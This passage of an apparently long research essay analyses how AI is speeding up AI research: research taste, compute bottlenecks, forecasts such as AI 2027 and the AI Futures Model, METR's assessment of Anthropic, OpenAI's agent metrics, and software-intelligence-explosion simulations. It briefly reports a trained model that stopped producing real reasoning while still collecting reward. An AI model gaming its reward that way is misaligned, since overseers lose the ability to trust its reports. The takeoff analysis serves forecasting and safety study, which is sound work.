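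The survey would be easy to run, but managers could not plausibly tell a pace of 1.41 from one of 1.38. A trial with AI labour could increase the amount of labour a hundredfold. At that increase, the formula gives a pace of 10 at ρ = 0 and 3.9 at ρ = −0.4. The trial would still need some experiments near the size of the largest models, because Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ over whether research needs experiments that large.

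## Research taste and how it is acquired

Two researchers with the same chips can progress at very different rates if one chooses better experiments. Research taste is the average value of the experiments a researcher chooses, so better taste raises the average gain per experiment in the identity from the first section.

Implementation skill determines whether the code tests the idea, and speed determines how soon a run can start. Better taste still helps when a company's chips are always busy, but a faster programmer adds little because the next experiment just waits longer in the queue.

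Taste is hard to measure on its own because bugs can hide good choices. Sherburn's test reduces this problem by having the same coding agent run everyone's experiments. Better taste doesn't guarantee higher experiment efficiency. A researcher whose experiments are twice as valuable but use four times the compute makes half as much progress on a fixed compute budget.

### Taste in AI 2027

In AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, AI systems take over AI research within a few years. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate how fast that research would go. They divide it into experiment selection, which includes interpreting results, and experiment implementation. They expect AI to automate implementation first, because code is easier to check than a choice of experiment.

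| Milestone | Speed of software progress, compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher, as good as the best person | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times |
| Superintelligence at every cognitive task | 2,000 times |

In AI 2027, the superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster but progress only five times faster, because people still choose the experiments and the experiments still take time to run. The superintelligent researcher is twice as far above the best person, on a logarithmic scale, as the best person is above a company's median researcher. AI 2027 puts the gap in taste between the median and best researchers at about threefold. If taste follows the same rule, the superintelligent researcher's experiments would be about nine times as valuable as the best person's.

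These numbers rest largely on judgement and on surveys of AI researchers. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the first superhuman coder to have at least the taste of a median researcher at a leading company. They give a 15% chance that its taste would already match that of the best researchers. If it doesn't, they estimate that people would need about four years to close the gap without AI help or extra compute.

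### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced these forecasts in December 2025. The group expects that improvements in taste would drive most of any software intelligence explosion. The model's core is

*research effort = taste × experiment throughput*

*growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ S^β*

where S is software efficiency and β measures how much harder progress becomes as S rises. Throughput comes from coding labour and experiment compute, through the CES formula of the previous section with ρ at about −0.155. The model also discounts parallel work, so 100 times as many coders count as about ten times. More coding therefore runs into the compute ceiling, while taste multiplies whatever throughput the chips allow. The forecasters are very unsure where the ceiling is. Their 90% range for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour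 runs from 2 to 201 times.

Taste improves as AI systems become more capable. If each doubling of S multiplies AI taste by 2^m, the growth rate is proportional to S^(m−β) once AI does all the research on fixed compute. Progress therefore accelerates from better taste alone if m is greater than β. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

The loop sustains itself in 38% of the project's simulations. In the median case, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In the simplified formula, successive doublings lengthen by a factor of 2^(β/m − 1), so a 20% increase implies that β is about 1.26 times m. Taste would have to respond about 26% more strongly to software progress for the loop to sustain itself, which is a small margin given how uncertain β and m are.

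The model assumes that taste follows a lognormal distribution among human researchers, with the best 1 in 1,000 having 3.7 times the taste of the median. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. A survey with 12 responses supports this pattern up to the top of the human range, but the model extrapolates beyond it. At the same rate, an AI system nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments about 45 times as valuable as the median researcher's, and nobody knows whether such experiments exist. The model includes an upper limit on taste, which slows its growth.

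The forecasters based their estimate of how quickly AI research taste improves on how quickly AI systems have passed through the human range on other measures. This is weak evidence about taste, and the model's takeoff speed is very sensitive to the estimate. Sherburn later found that the best models' compute efficiency doubled about every three months, which is more direct evidence but covers only eight problems.

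The model also calculates a company's taste as the average across its researchers, with AI systems replacing the people they surpass. In a company of 1,000, the best researcher would contribute only about 0.3% of the total, even if that person sets the direction for everyone else.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats research taste and software engineering as one skill. METR warns that complex models can overfit and depend too much on their assumptions. But a model that combines the two skills cannot show what happens if coding improves much faster than taste.

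### What five researchers expected

In March 2024, Forethought asked its five interviewees, current and former employees of leading AI companies, how much faster AI progress would be with 900 times the labour. It summarises their answers as between 2 and 20 times. The table converts each researcher's estimates for different periods into a pace. The last two columns show how much faster the experimental part of a project would go:

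| Researcher | Overall pace | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments wherever possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 15% faster | 5% faster |
| 2 | 3.3 times | Less than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) | More than from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 10% to 15% faster | 15% to 20% faster |

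They disagreed most about how much better experiment selection could get. One argued that many people already select experiments very well, that noise limits how well anyone can choose them, and that past experiments are little help in deciding where to look next. Another thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest. If 1% of experiments produced half of all progress, a researcher who could recognise them in advance would gain 50 times as much from each experiment as someone with average taste, until those experiments ran out.

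The AI workers in this scenario are only as skilled as the employees they copy, so the estimates cover the gain from having more time to think about each experiment but not any gain from better judgement. Forethought found the five respondents through its own contacts and thinks they represent people who expect fairly fast progress.

### Amdahl's law

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that the largest speed-ups in the AI 2027 forecast are implausible. According to Amdahl's law, making a share p of some work s times faster makes the whole 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If AI can't speed up 1% of the work, the total speed-up can't exceed 100-fold, however fast the rest becomes. A 2,000-fold speed-up requires AI to accelerate at least 99.95% of the work. AI research includes collecting data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing safety, and some of this will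 probably be hard to automate.

Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that better taste can make up for slow implementation. Suppose implementation takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up. Speeding up the rest of their work could then at most double the pace of progress. But if AI chose experiments five times as valuable, progress would be at least five times as fast. According to the critique, however, research involves too many different activities for progress to be a simple product of two factors, and AI will probably learn to run experiments long before it learns to choose them well.

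In response, defenders of the forecast pointed out that its superhuman researcher does every research task 30 times as fast as people, so no task stays at human speed. *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* concedes that the original critique misunderstood this milestone, but still doubts the highest speed-ups.

However, thinking faster doesn't shorten a training run. If extra labour can raise throughput only tenfold on fixed chips, a 2,000-fold speed-up requires experiments 200 times as valuable as today's. On the AI Futures Model's scale, that corresponds to research taste more than 12 standard deviations above the median researcher's.

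### Apple picking

Tom Cunningham's apple-picking model gives another reason to doubt that agents can keep up a high pace. Agents quickly pick the low-hanging apples, or easy improvements, and then get stuck, while people work more slowly but can reach higher. In March 2026, Cunningham loosely estimated that agents could advance an optimisation problem about as far as a month of professional effort would. A company should therefore use agents first and then people, until stronger agents can make the next, harder improvements.

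In the AI Futures Model, an agent with a given level of taste makes every experiment more valuable by the same factor. In the apple-picking model, the value of an agent's experiments falls towards zero as it works, so more compute soon adds little. Each new AI model brings a one-time jump in progress, although total progress may look smooth because companies release models often and human discoveries create new opportunities for agents.

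The nanoGPT speedrun fits this pattern in part. The Muon optimiser, a human invention, cut training time by 21%, while two early improvements made with AI help saved about 1% each. Claude Fable 5's progress also slowed sharply after its first day on the optimiser track, although people might have slowed down just as much. But Claude closed most of the gap to the best human result without a fundamentally new method, so there may be more than a month's worth of easy improvements to find. The pattern also stops applying if AI systems learn to do everything human researchers can.

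### How researchers learn taste

On one view, research taste is a set of rules of thumb that researchers learn from the outcomes of experiments, either directly or through papers and colleagues. It goes out of date as research moves to new methods and larger models. It grows faster when researchers see more outcomes and learn more from each. New experiments require compute, so extra labour alone cannot improve taste much.

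Suppose a laboratory learns from 100 results a year, and half of what it knows goes out of date every year. Its knowledge settles at the equivalent of 200 results. An archive of 2,000 old results would give it a big head start, but only 125 of them would still be useful after four years. Now suppose better taste makes the field move four times as fast on the same chips. The laboratory still gets 100 results a year, but half of what it knows now goes out of date every three months. The archive shrinks to 125 useful results in one year, and the laboratory's own knowledge settles at only 50. If better taste speeds up the field while compute stays fixed, taste can therefore get worse again.

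Others expect AI systems to learn much more from the same experiments because all copies of a system can share what they see. Human colleagues share results too, but they lose more information in the process. If a field needs 1,000 experiments to advance one step, a human expert might follow ten closely, while an AI system could study every one. It could also learn from old research logs and interviews with researchers.

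An AI system might also compensate for weak taste by reasoning for longer before each experiment. People who think taste is accumulated experience expect the returns to longer reasoning to diminish quickly.

Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest training AI systems to predict the results of experiments before anyone runs them, or to predict the breakthroughs made in the six months after their training data ends. They acknowledge that it is hard to get correct answers to train on. Published results provide some of these answers.

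### Predicting which idea will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built a test from conference papers. Each of its 1,585 questions describes two ideas with the same goal and asks which one did better on most of the benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 other pairs and gave it summaries of related earlier papers. It answered 77% of the questions correctly. At least one idea in each test pair appeared after the model's training data ended.

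For comparison, 25 researchers judged 45 difficult pairs from their own areas of language research. Five of them judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance, while the trained model was right on 29 (64.4%). The difference is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be luck. The most accurate expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, would together have got 27 right. The result is better evidence that experts find such predictions hard than that the model is far ahead of them.

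Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. But they counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it with the ideas in both orders, so guessing independently each time would score 25%. If a model gave the same answer in both orders on 80% of pairs and scored 52% overall, it would be right on 65% of those consistent pairs. Models without the extra training may therefore have some taste that this score doesn't reflect.

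The trained model also scored 63.6% on ideas from 35 unpublished projects, some of them proposed by AI. It could not have read the results beforehand.

A much smaller model can learn the task too. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of methods from public leaderboards. It scored 77.1% on new pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. However, the training and test ideas came from the same leaderboards and years, so the model was partly filling gaps in a ranking it had seen during training. On recent results from outside language research, the model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%.

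In both studies, the models learned more from outcomes than from explanations. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own reasoning about past pairs, it scored only 48%. Mule and colleagues rewarded one version of their model for correct answers and for laying out its reasoning. Partway through training, it stopped producing any real reasoning but still scored 72.7%. A model can apparently learn this kind of taste without being able to explain it.

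Research taste includes deciding which questions are worth asking, as well as choosing between described methods. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Other researchers agreed on 77%, but only because the test keeps clear-cut cases. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with each other just 53% of the time. Nobody ran the proposed experiments, so the test measures agreement with experts rather than whether anyone is right. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* instead measures taste by how quickly papers gain citations, which rewards popular ideas as well as useful ones.

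### Records or longer reasoning

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, directly compared learning from records with reasoning for longer. They ran 2,653 experiments in nine settings, most of them involving pretraining small models. They then asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effects of changes it had not seen tested. This table shows how well its predicted ranking matched the true one in one setting, where 1 is a perfect match:

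| Reasoning effort | Past results supplied | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 0.61 |
| Maximum | No | 0.65 |
| Low | Yes | 0.89 |

Records also mattered more than the choice of model. Of 13 models, the worst with records (0.64) scored slightly higher than the best without them (0.62). But reasoning can help more on other tasks. In Baig and colleagues' test, Fable 5 scored 48% at low effort and 60% at maximum.

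Some of the knowledge carried over to new settings. With records only from four other pretraining setups, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73. When Opus 5 picked three of 16 candidate experiments, these records roughly halved the average loss from missing the best one. They helped in four of the five setups and made little difference in the fifth.

Using old records well also requires understanding how the settings differ. A simple method that averages the results of similar past experiments reached a correlation of only 0.36, lower than Opus 5's with no records. In one case, it predicted that a variant of Muon would help because Muon had helped elsewhere. But the new setup already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse, as Opus 5 had predicted without any records.

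These results suggest that taste learned from old experiments can remain useful when the setting changes. But all five setups train similar models with 100 to 190 million parameters, so the test provides little evidence about how well taste transfers to a new kind of training or a far larger model. Wang and colleagues also did not give human researchers the same records, so people might benefit from them as much.

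In a longer test, Opus 5 chose 24 experiments over eight rounds. Starting with records of 244 experiments from the same setup improved its best result by 15.8%, and starting with 244 from other setups improved it by 11.6%. The records came from ten times as many experiments as the search used, so producing them for one search would not make sense.

However, an AI company already has such records because ordinary research produces them. Wang and colleagues' experiments took 171,862 GPU-hours in total, only slightly more than Hugging Face used on ablations and debugging for SmolLM3. If a company records its failures as carefully as its successes, its agents can learn from both without using more experiment compute.

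## What records from inside AI companies show

Outside tests can measure parts of AI research, but only AI companies' own records can show whether the whole process has sped up. Faster progress could come from running more experiments, making them cheaper or choosing better ones. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published some of their records, and Anthropic let an outside group examine many more.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

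From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small team from METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics and staffing figures, but did not try the unreleased models itself. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

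In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR.

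The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. In METR's main analysis, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks varies, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

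Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. If the earlier figures were too low, the speed-up is probably less than 1.9.

Part of the rise may also be a single jump. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, together with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump from building a bigger model would not mean Anthropic had become better at research. METR considers a jump alone unlikely because newer unreleased models kept up the faster pace.

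Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

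Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis might have shown whether a lack of chips delays Anthropic's experiments. It might not have settled the question, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

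### Other explanations for the speed-up

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the total speed-up is 1.9-fold, AI's contribution would be about 1.7-fold. METR says this estimate is very uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed about AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

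METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Experiment compute might still explain it. Tadepalli argues that R&D compute accounts for much of Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic's compute was already growing before October 2025, so METR's baseline includes the effect of that growth. Experiment compute could therefore explain the acceleration only if it began to grow faster or if each additional chip became more useful.

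Progress may also have become easier for a while. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives the example of reinforcement learning, which brought large gains without a matching increase in research effort. And if Anthropic began training its models on more benchmark-like tasks after October 2025, AECI would have risen faster than the models' usefulness.

AECI measures the output of research, so it cannot show how many experiments Anthropic ran or how much researchers learned from each one. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR in an interview that coding up a single idea used to take up to two days, so people left some experiments undone. With AI help, they now test many more. The added experiments may be less valuable on average, since people presumably skipped their least promising ideas first.

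### From lines of code to research speed

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much faster research would have to be for people to write that much code.

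Suppose researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, and their code output has grown by a factor M. In the simplest model, total research output grows by

*U = M^β*

Kwa assumes that β is one-half. With M = 8, U is √8, or about 2.8. This assumes that AI helps only with coding.

The model also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between code and other research work, σ, is 1. Surprisingly, the answer hardly changes if it isn't:

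| Elasticity σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Research speed-up U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 times | 32% | 2.80 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will spend less time coding. To produce eight times as much code, they would then need AI to make coding much more than eight times as fast, which would free many hours for other work. If code can replace other work, they will spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour is enough. The two effects nearly cancel out when M is close to e², or about 7.4. The answer depends more on σ if the increase in code is larger or smaller than that.

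Kwa's estimate of the research speed-up falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. It falls further if AI writes longer code for the same purpose. In an earlier METR trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a central figure of 1.83. Correcting for that figure would lower the speed-up to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also be writing programs of little value because coding with AI is easy or fun. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5, although some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

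Research needs compute as well as labour, so making researchers 2.5 times as fast speeds up AI progress by less than 2.5 times. Kwa uses a rule from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this rule, a researcher speed-up of 2.5 raises the pace by a factor of 1.7, and a speed-up of 2.83 raises it by a factor of 1.8. These figures are close to AI's share of the acceleration in METR's assessment, which is somewhat reassuring, but each estimate is so uncertain that the agreement could be a coincidence.

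Employees' own impressions suggest a much larger gain. In a March 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this would literally mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical employees could instead do four hours of work in every hour. The essay describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

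By October, employees voting with emoji in informal Slack polls estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them 12 times as fast. Under Greenblatt's rule, researchers who really worked 12 times as fast would make progress about four times as fast, which is beyond METR's range. Developers made the same kind of error in METR's earlier trial, where they believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

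### OpenAI's count of experiments

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI links the increase to greater use of its coding agents, but notes that its available compute has also grown significantly.

Outsiders can't separate these causes unless the company publishes its compute per experiment. They can tell that its researchers run more experiments, but not whether each one uses less compute.

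According to the same report, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure counts running time, so agents ran for 24.8 hours for every eight hours of human work. The figure includes agents started by other agents, and several can run at once. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless approach still adds a full workday.

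Spending on agents is an equally indirect measure of progress. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the highest figure at $23,000 a day. Running agents also leaves less chip time for experiments, because the same chips cannot do both at once.

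### Signs of cheaper experiments

Agents can write faster training code, which lets a company run more experiments with the same compute. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The speedup in Anthropic's real experiments is probably far smaller, because its engineers have presumably already optimised the code they use every day.

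Agents can also reduce waste by catching faults. OpenAI's researchers increasingly use them to monitor runs and fix technical problems. Several teams that held help sessions for troubleshooting experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. This saves people's time. It also saves compute if agents find bugs before a run starts or notice failed runs sooner, but OpenAI did not report how many runs fail or how much compute those failures use.

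OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. Udinmwen cites its findings that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Agents that are good at monitoring runs can make experiments more efficient, provided they don't often stop good runs by mistake.

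### Who chooses the experiments

There is much less evidence that AI has improved the choice of experiments. OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. It also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total.

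That fraction may understate the agents' influence. An agent can recommend dropping a project in one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines. Agents also make many small choices during a task, such as which settings to try first, and OpenAI's categories may count these as coding or running experiments.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours. The figures cover only tasks with a clear outcome, so they exclude much of the work where judgement matters most.

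In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from data on real work that agents are far less capable than forecasts suggest. Some forecasts extrapolate from METR's measurements of task length, which Kinniment and colleagues updated in November. At an 80% success rate, such estimates give task lengths 33 times as long as agents manage inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as they manage inside Google. This is a useful warning against applying benchmark results directly to research. But researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and they probably delegate harder ones as agents improve, so success rates can rise slowly even if agents are improving quickly.

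In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may not detect when a person made the crucial decision. It also doesn't measure whether Claude led the work better than a person would have.

By Amdahl's law, if the work Claude led had taken no time and AI had not helped with the other 74%, research would have been only 1.35 times as fast. A twofold speed-up would therefore have to come largely from AI helping people with work they still lead. METR's interviews are consistent with this, although employees also described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training.

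The most direct statement about research judgement is Anthropic's April 2026 description of Mythos Preview. Kwa reports that the company said the acceleration was concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgement. Models have improved since then, but the public evidence is still much stronger for faster implementation than for better research judgement.

### Whether compute still limits research

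A security restriction at OpenAI happens to provide some evidence about whether the company is short of ideas or chips. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because they might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the drop, so total chip use hardly changed.

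Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, as one would expect if compute were the bottleneck rather than ideas or programming time. But the replacement experiments may have been less valuable, since researchers had given them lower priority before the restrictions.

Davidson draws a different lesson from METR's assessment. He argues that if extra labour has already made progress about twice as fast, compute cannot be as severe a bottleneck as some economists believe. With equal weights on labour and compute, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 would limit progress to twice the original pace, however much labour was added, so a twofold speed-up would be hard to reconcile with that view. But if AI's own contribution is only 1.7-fold, it is below that limit and therefore consistent with an elasticity of 0.5.

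Higher ceilings are even harder to rule out. In the same formula, a 1.7-fold speed-up requires 2.9 times the labour at an elasticity of 1 and 3.3 times at an elasticity of 0.71. Estimates of how much AI has increased research labour are far too rough to tell these two cases apart. Anthropic's compute also grew during this period, so the data do not show what more labour can achieve with fixed compute. Davidson updates only slightly on this point and still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later.

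Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

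The two statements are compatible because training compute and experiment compute serve different purposes. A company can use better algorithms to build a stronger model without a larger final training run, but it needs experiments to find those algorithms. Rapid algorithmic progress therefore doesn't show that experiments now need little compute, since it could equally result from a company using most of its compute on them.

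Smaller final runs make large experiments more affordable. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 110 million GPU-hours at the speed of SmolLM3's small tests. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $220 million, or roughly 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A test at a tenth of that scale would cost about $22 million. Anthropic could afford many such tests, but it would still have to choose carefully because it would have far more ideas than it could test at that size.

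## From experiment efficiency to takeoff speed

A company can double the pace of its research without starting a takeoff. In the first section's example, a laboratory that doubled its experiment efficiency once went from 5% progress a week to 10%. In reality, it would struggle to keep up the 10% pace, because faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling Anthropic's overall pace at first took a four- to ninefold increase in research labour. After several months, holding that pace may take about a tenfold increase.

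Gains in experiment efficiency that grow with AI capability can speed up further AI progress. Suppose that each time the laboratory's software became twice as efficient, its experiments did too. The laboratory could then run twice as many tests on the same chips in the same time. If the next doubling of software efficiency took less than twice as many tests as the last one, it would arrive sooner, and progress would accelerate.

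### Returns to software research

The returns to software research, r, measure the strength of this feedback. They are the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson explain the idea with an imaginary AI system that writes one research paper a month. Once it has written two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two such systems, and after the next doubling they can run four. What happens next depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find:

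| Papers needed for each doubling | Months for each doubling | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. In the last row, it would become infinite after eight months if software had no limits. If r is below 1, progress slows but can still be fast for a while. With an r of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, software would improve about 30-fold in ten months.

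To estimate r, researchers compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of the research effort behind it. Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson guess that r is currently between 1 and 4 for AI software as a whole, because models also become smarter and improve after pretraining. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stayed fixed, because past researchers had a growing supply of compute for experiments.

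All these figures rest on the assumption that a smarter AI system is equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of the first GPT paper. If some research tasks require abilities that adding more copies can't supply, r overstates what efficiency gains alone can achieve.

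### A simulated takeoff

Davidson and Houlden used r to simulate a takeoff in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation begins when AI systems replace each researcher at a company with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast, and it holds chips fixed from then on. Software progress immediately jumps to between 2 and 32 times its recent pace, with a median of 8. After that, the time for each doubling changes according to

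*next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))*

where p measures how strongly the pace responds to extra AI researchers working in parallel. Its median is 0.3. The returns, r, start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and fall to zero as software approaches its limits. Those limits are 6 to 16 years away at recent rates of progress.

Davidson and Houlden conclude that there is about a 60% chance of fitting three or more years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in ten or more. They attribute half of recent progress to software and half to growing compute, so three years of progress on fixed chips requires six years of software progress. A sixfold jump is therefore enough if the pace then stays constant. This table compares their results with the chances if the pace never changed after the first jump:

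| Outcome | Simulation | Constant pace after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years in 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The feedback hardly changes the odds over a full year, because simulations in which progress accelerates roughly offset those in which it fades. The feedback matters much more over four months. At the median values, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before.

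The one-year forecast therefore depends mainly on the size of the first jump, which includes any gains from better experiments. Davidson and Houlden collected several estimates of this jump. Forethought's five interviewees implied a factor of about 10 when asked for a total, and 28 when asked about separate sources such as smaller tests and fewer bugs. A simple economic model gave a factor of 15. The median of 8 is deliberately cautious, but all of these numbers come from judgement or theory rather than measurement.

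The median r is also fragile. Davidson and Houlden start from the 1.4 for image recognition, raise it to 4 to allow for smarter models and better post-training, then cut it to 1.2, mainly because the supply of chips is fixed and returns diminish over time. Both adjustments are far larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1.

### When better algorithms make experiments cheaper

The simulation leaves out the possibility that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. In an example from Eth and Davidson, an algorithm that let a laptop train a model like GPT-3 would allow every researcher with a laptop to run experiments of that size.

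Figures from Ho and Whitfill's essay for Epoch AI show how much this could matter. They combine a threefold yearly gain in software efficiency with growth at OpenAI of about 3.7-fold a year in compute and 2.3-fold in staff. Compute gets two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third, so

*r = log 3 ÷ (⅔ log 3.7 + ⅓ log 2.3) ≈ 0.96*

This is the return when both inputs grow. If chips are fixed and only AI labour grows with software, the return falls by two thirds, to 0.32.

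Now suppose that the compute needed for each experiment falls as fast as software efficiency rises. Researchers must then have been able to run more and more experiments with the same compute in the past as well. That means they had more input than the formula assumes, so the estimate of r falls from 0.96 to 0.58. But AI labour and the number of experiments would both grow with software, even on fixed chips, so the full 0.58 would apply instead of a third of it. Overall, r would rise from 0.32 to 0.58, which is still below 1.

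Smarter AI researchers would raise r further. If each doubling of efficiency were worth two doublings of labour, as Davidson and Houlden assume, r would be 0.64 without more efficient experiments and 0.78 with them. These figures are all imprecise. Ho and Whitfill estimated higher returns when they measured research input by the number of published papers, although those estimates also fell below 1 once they accounted for fixed compute.

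### Frontier-size tests and long runs

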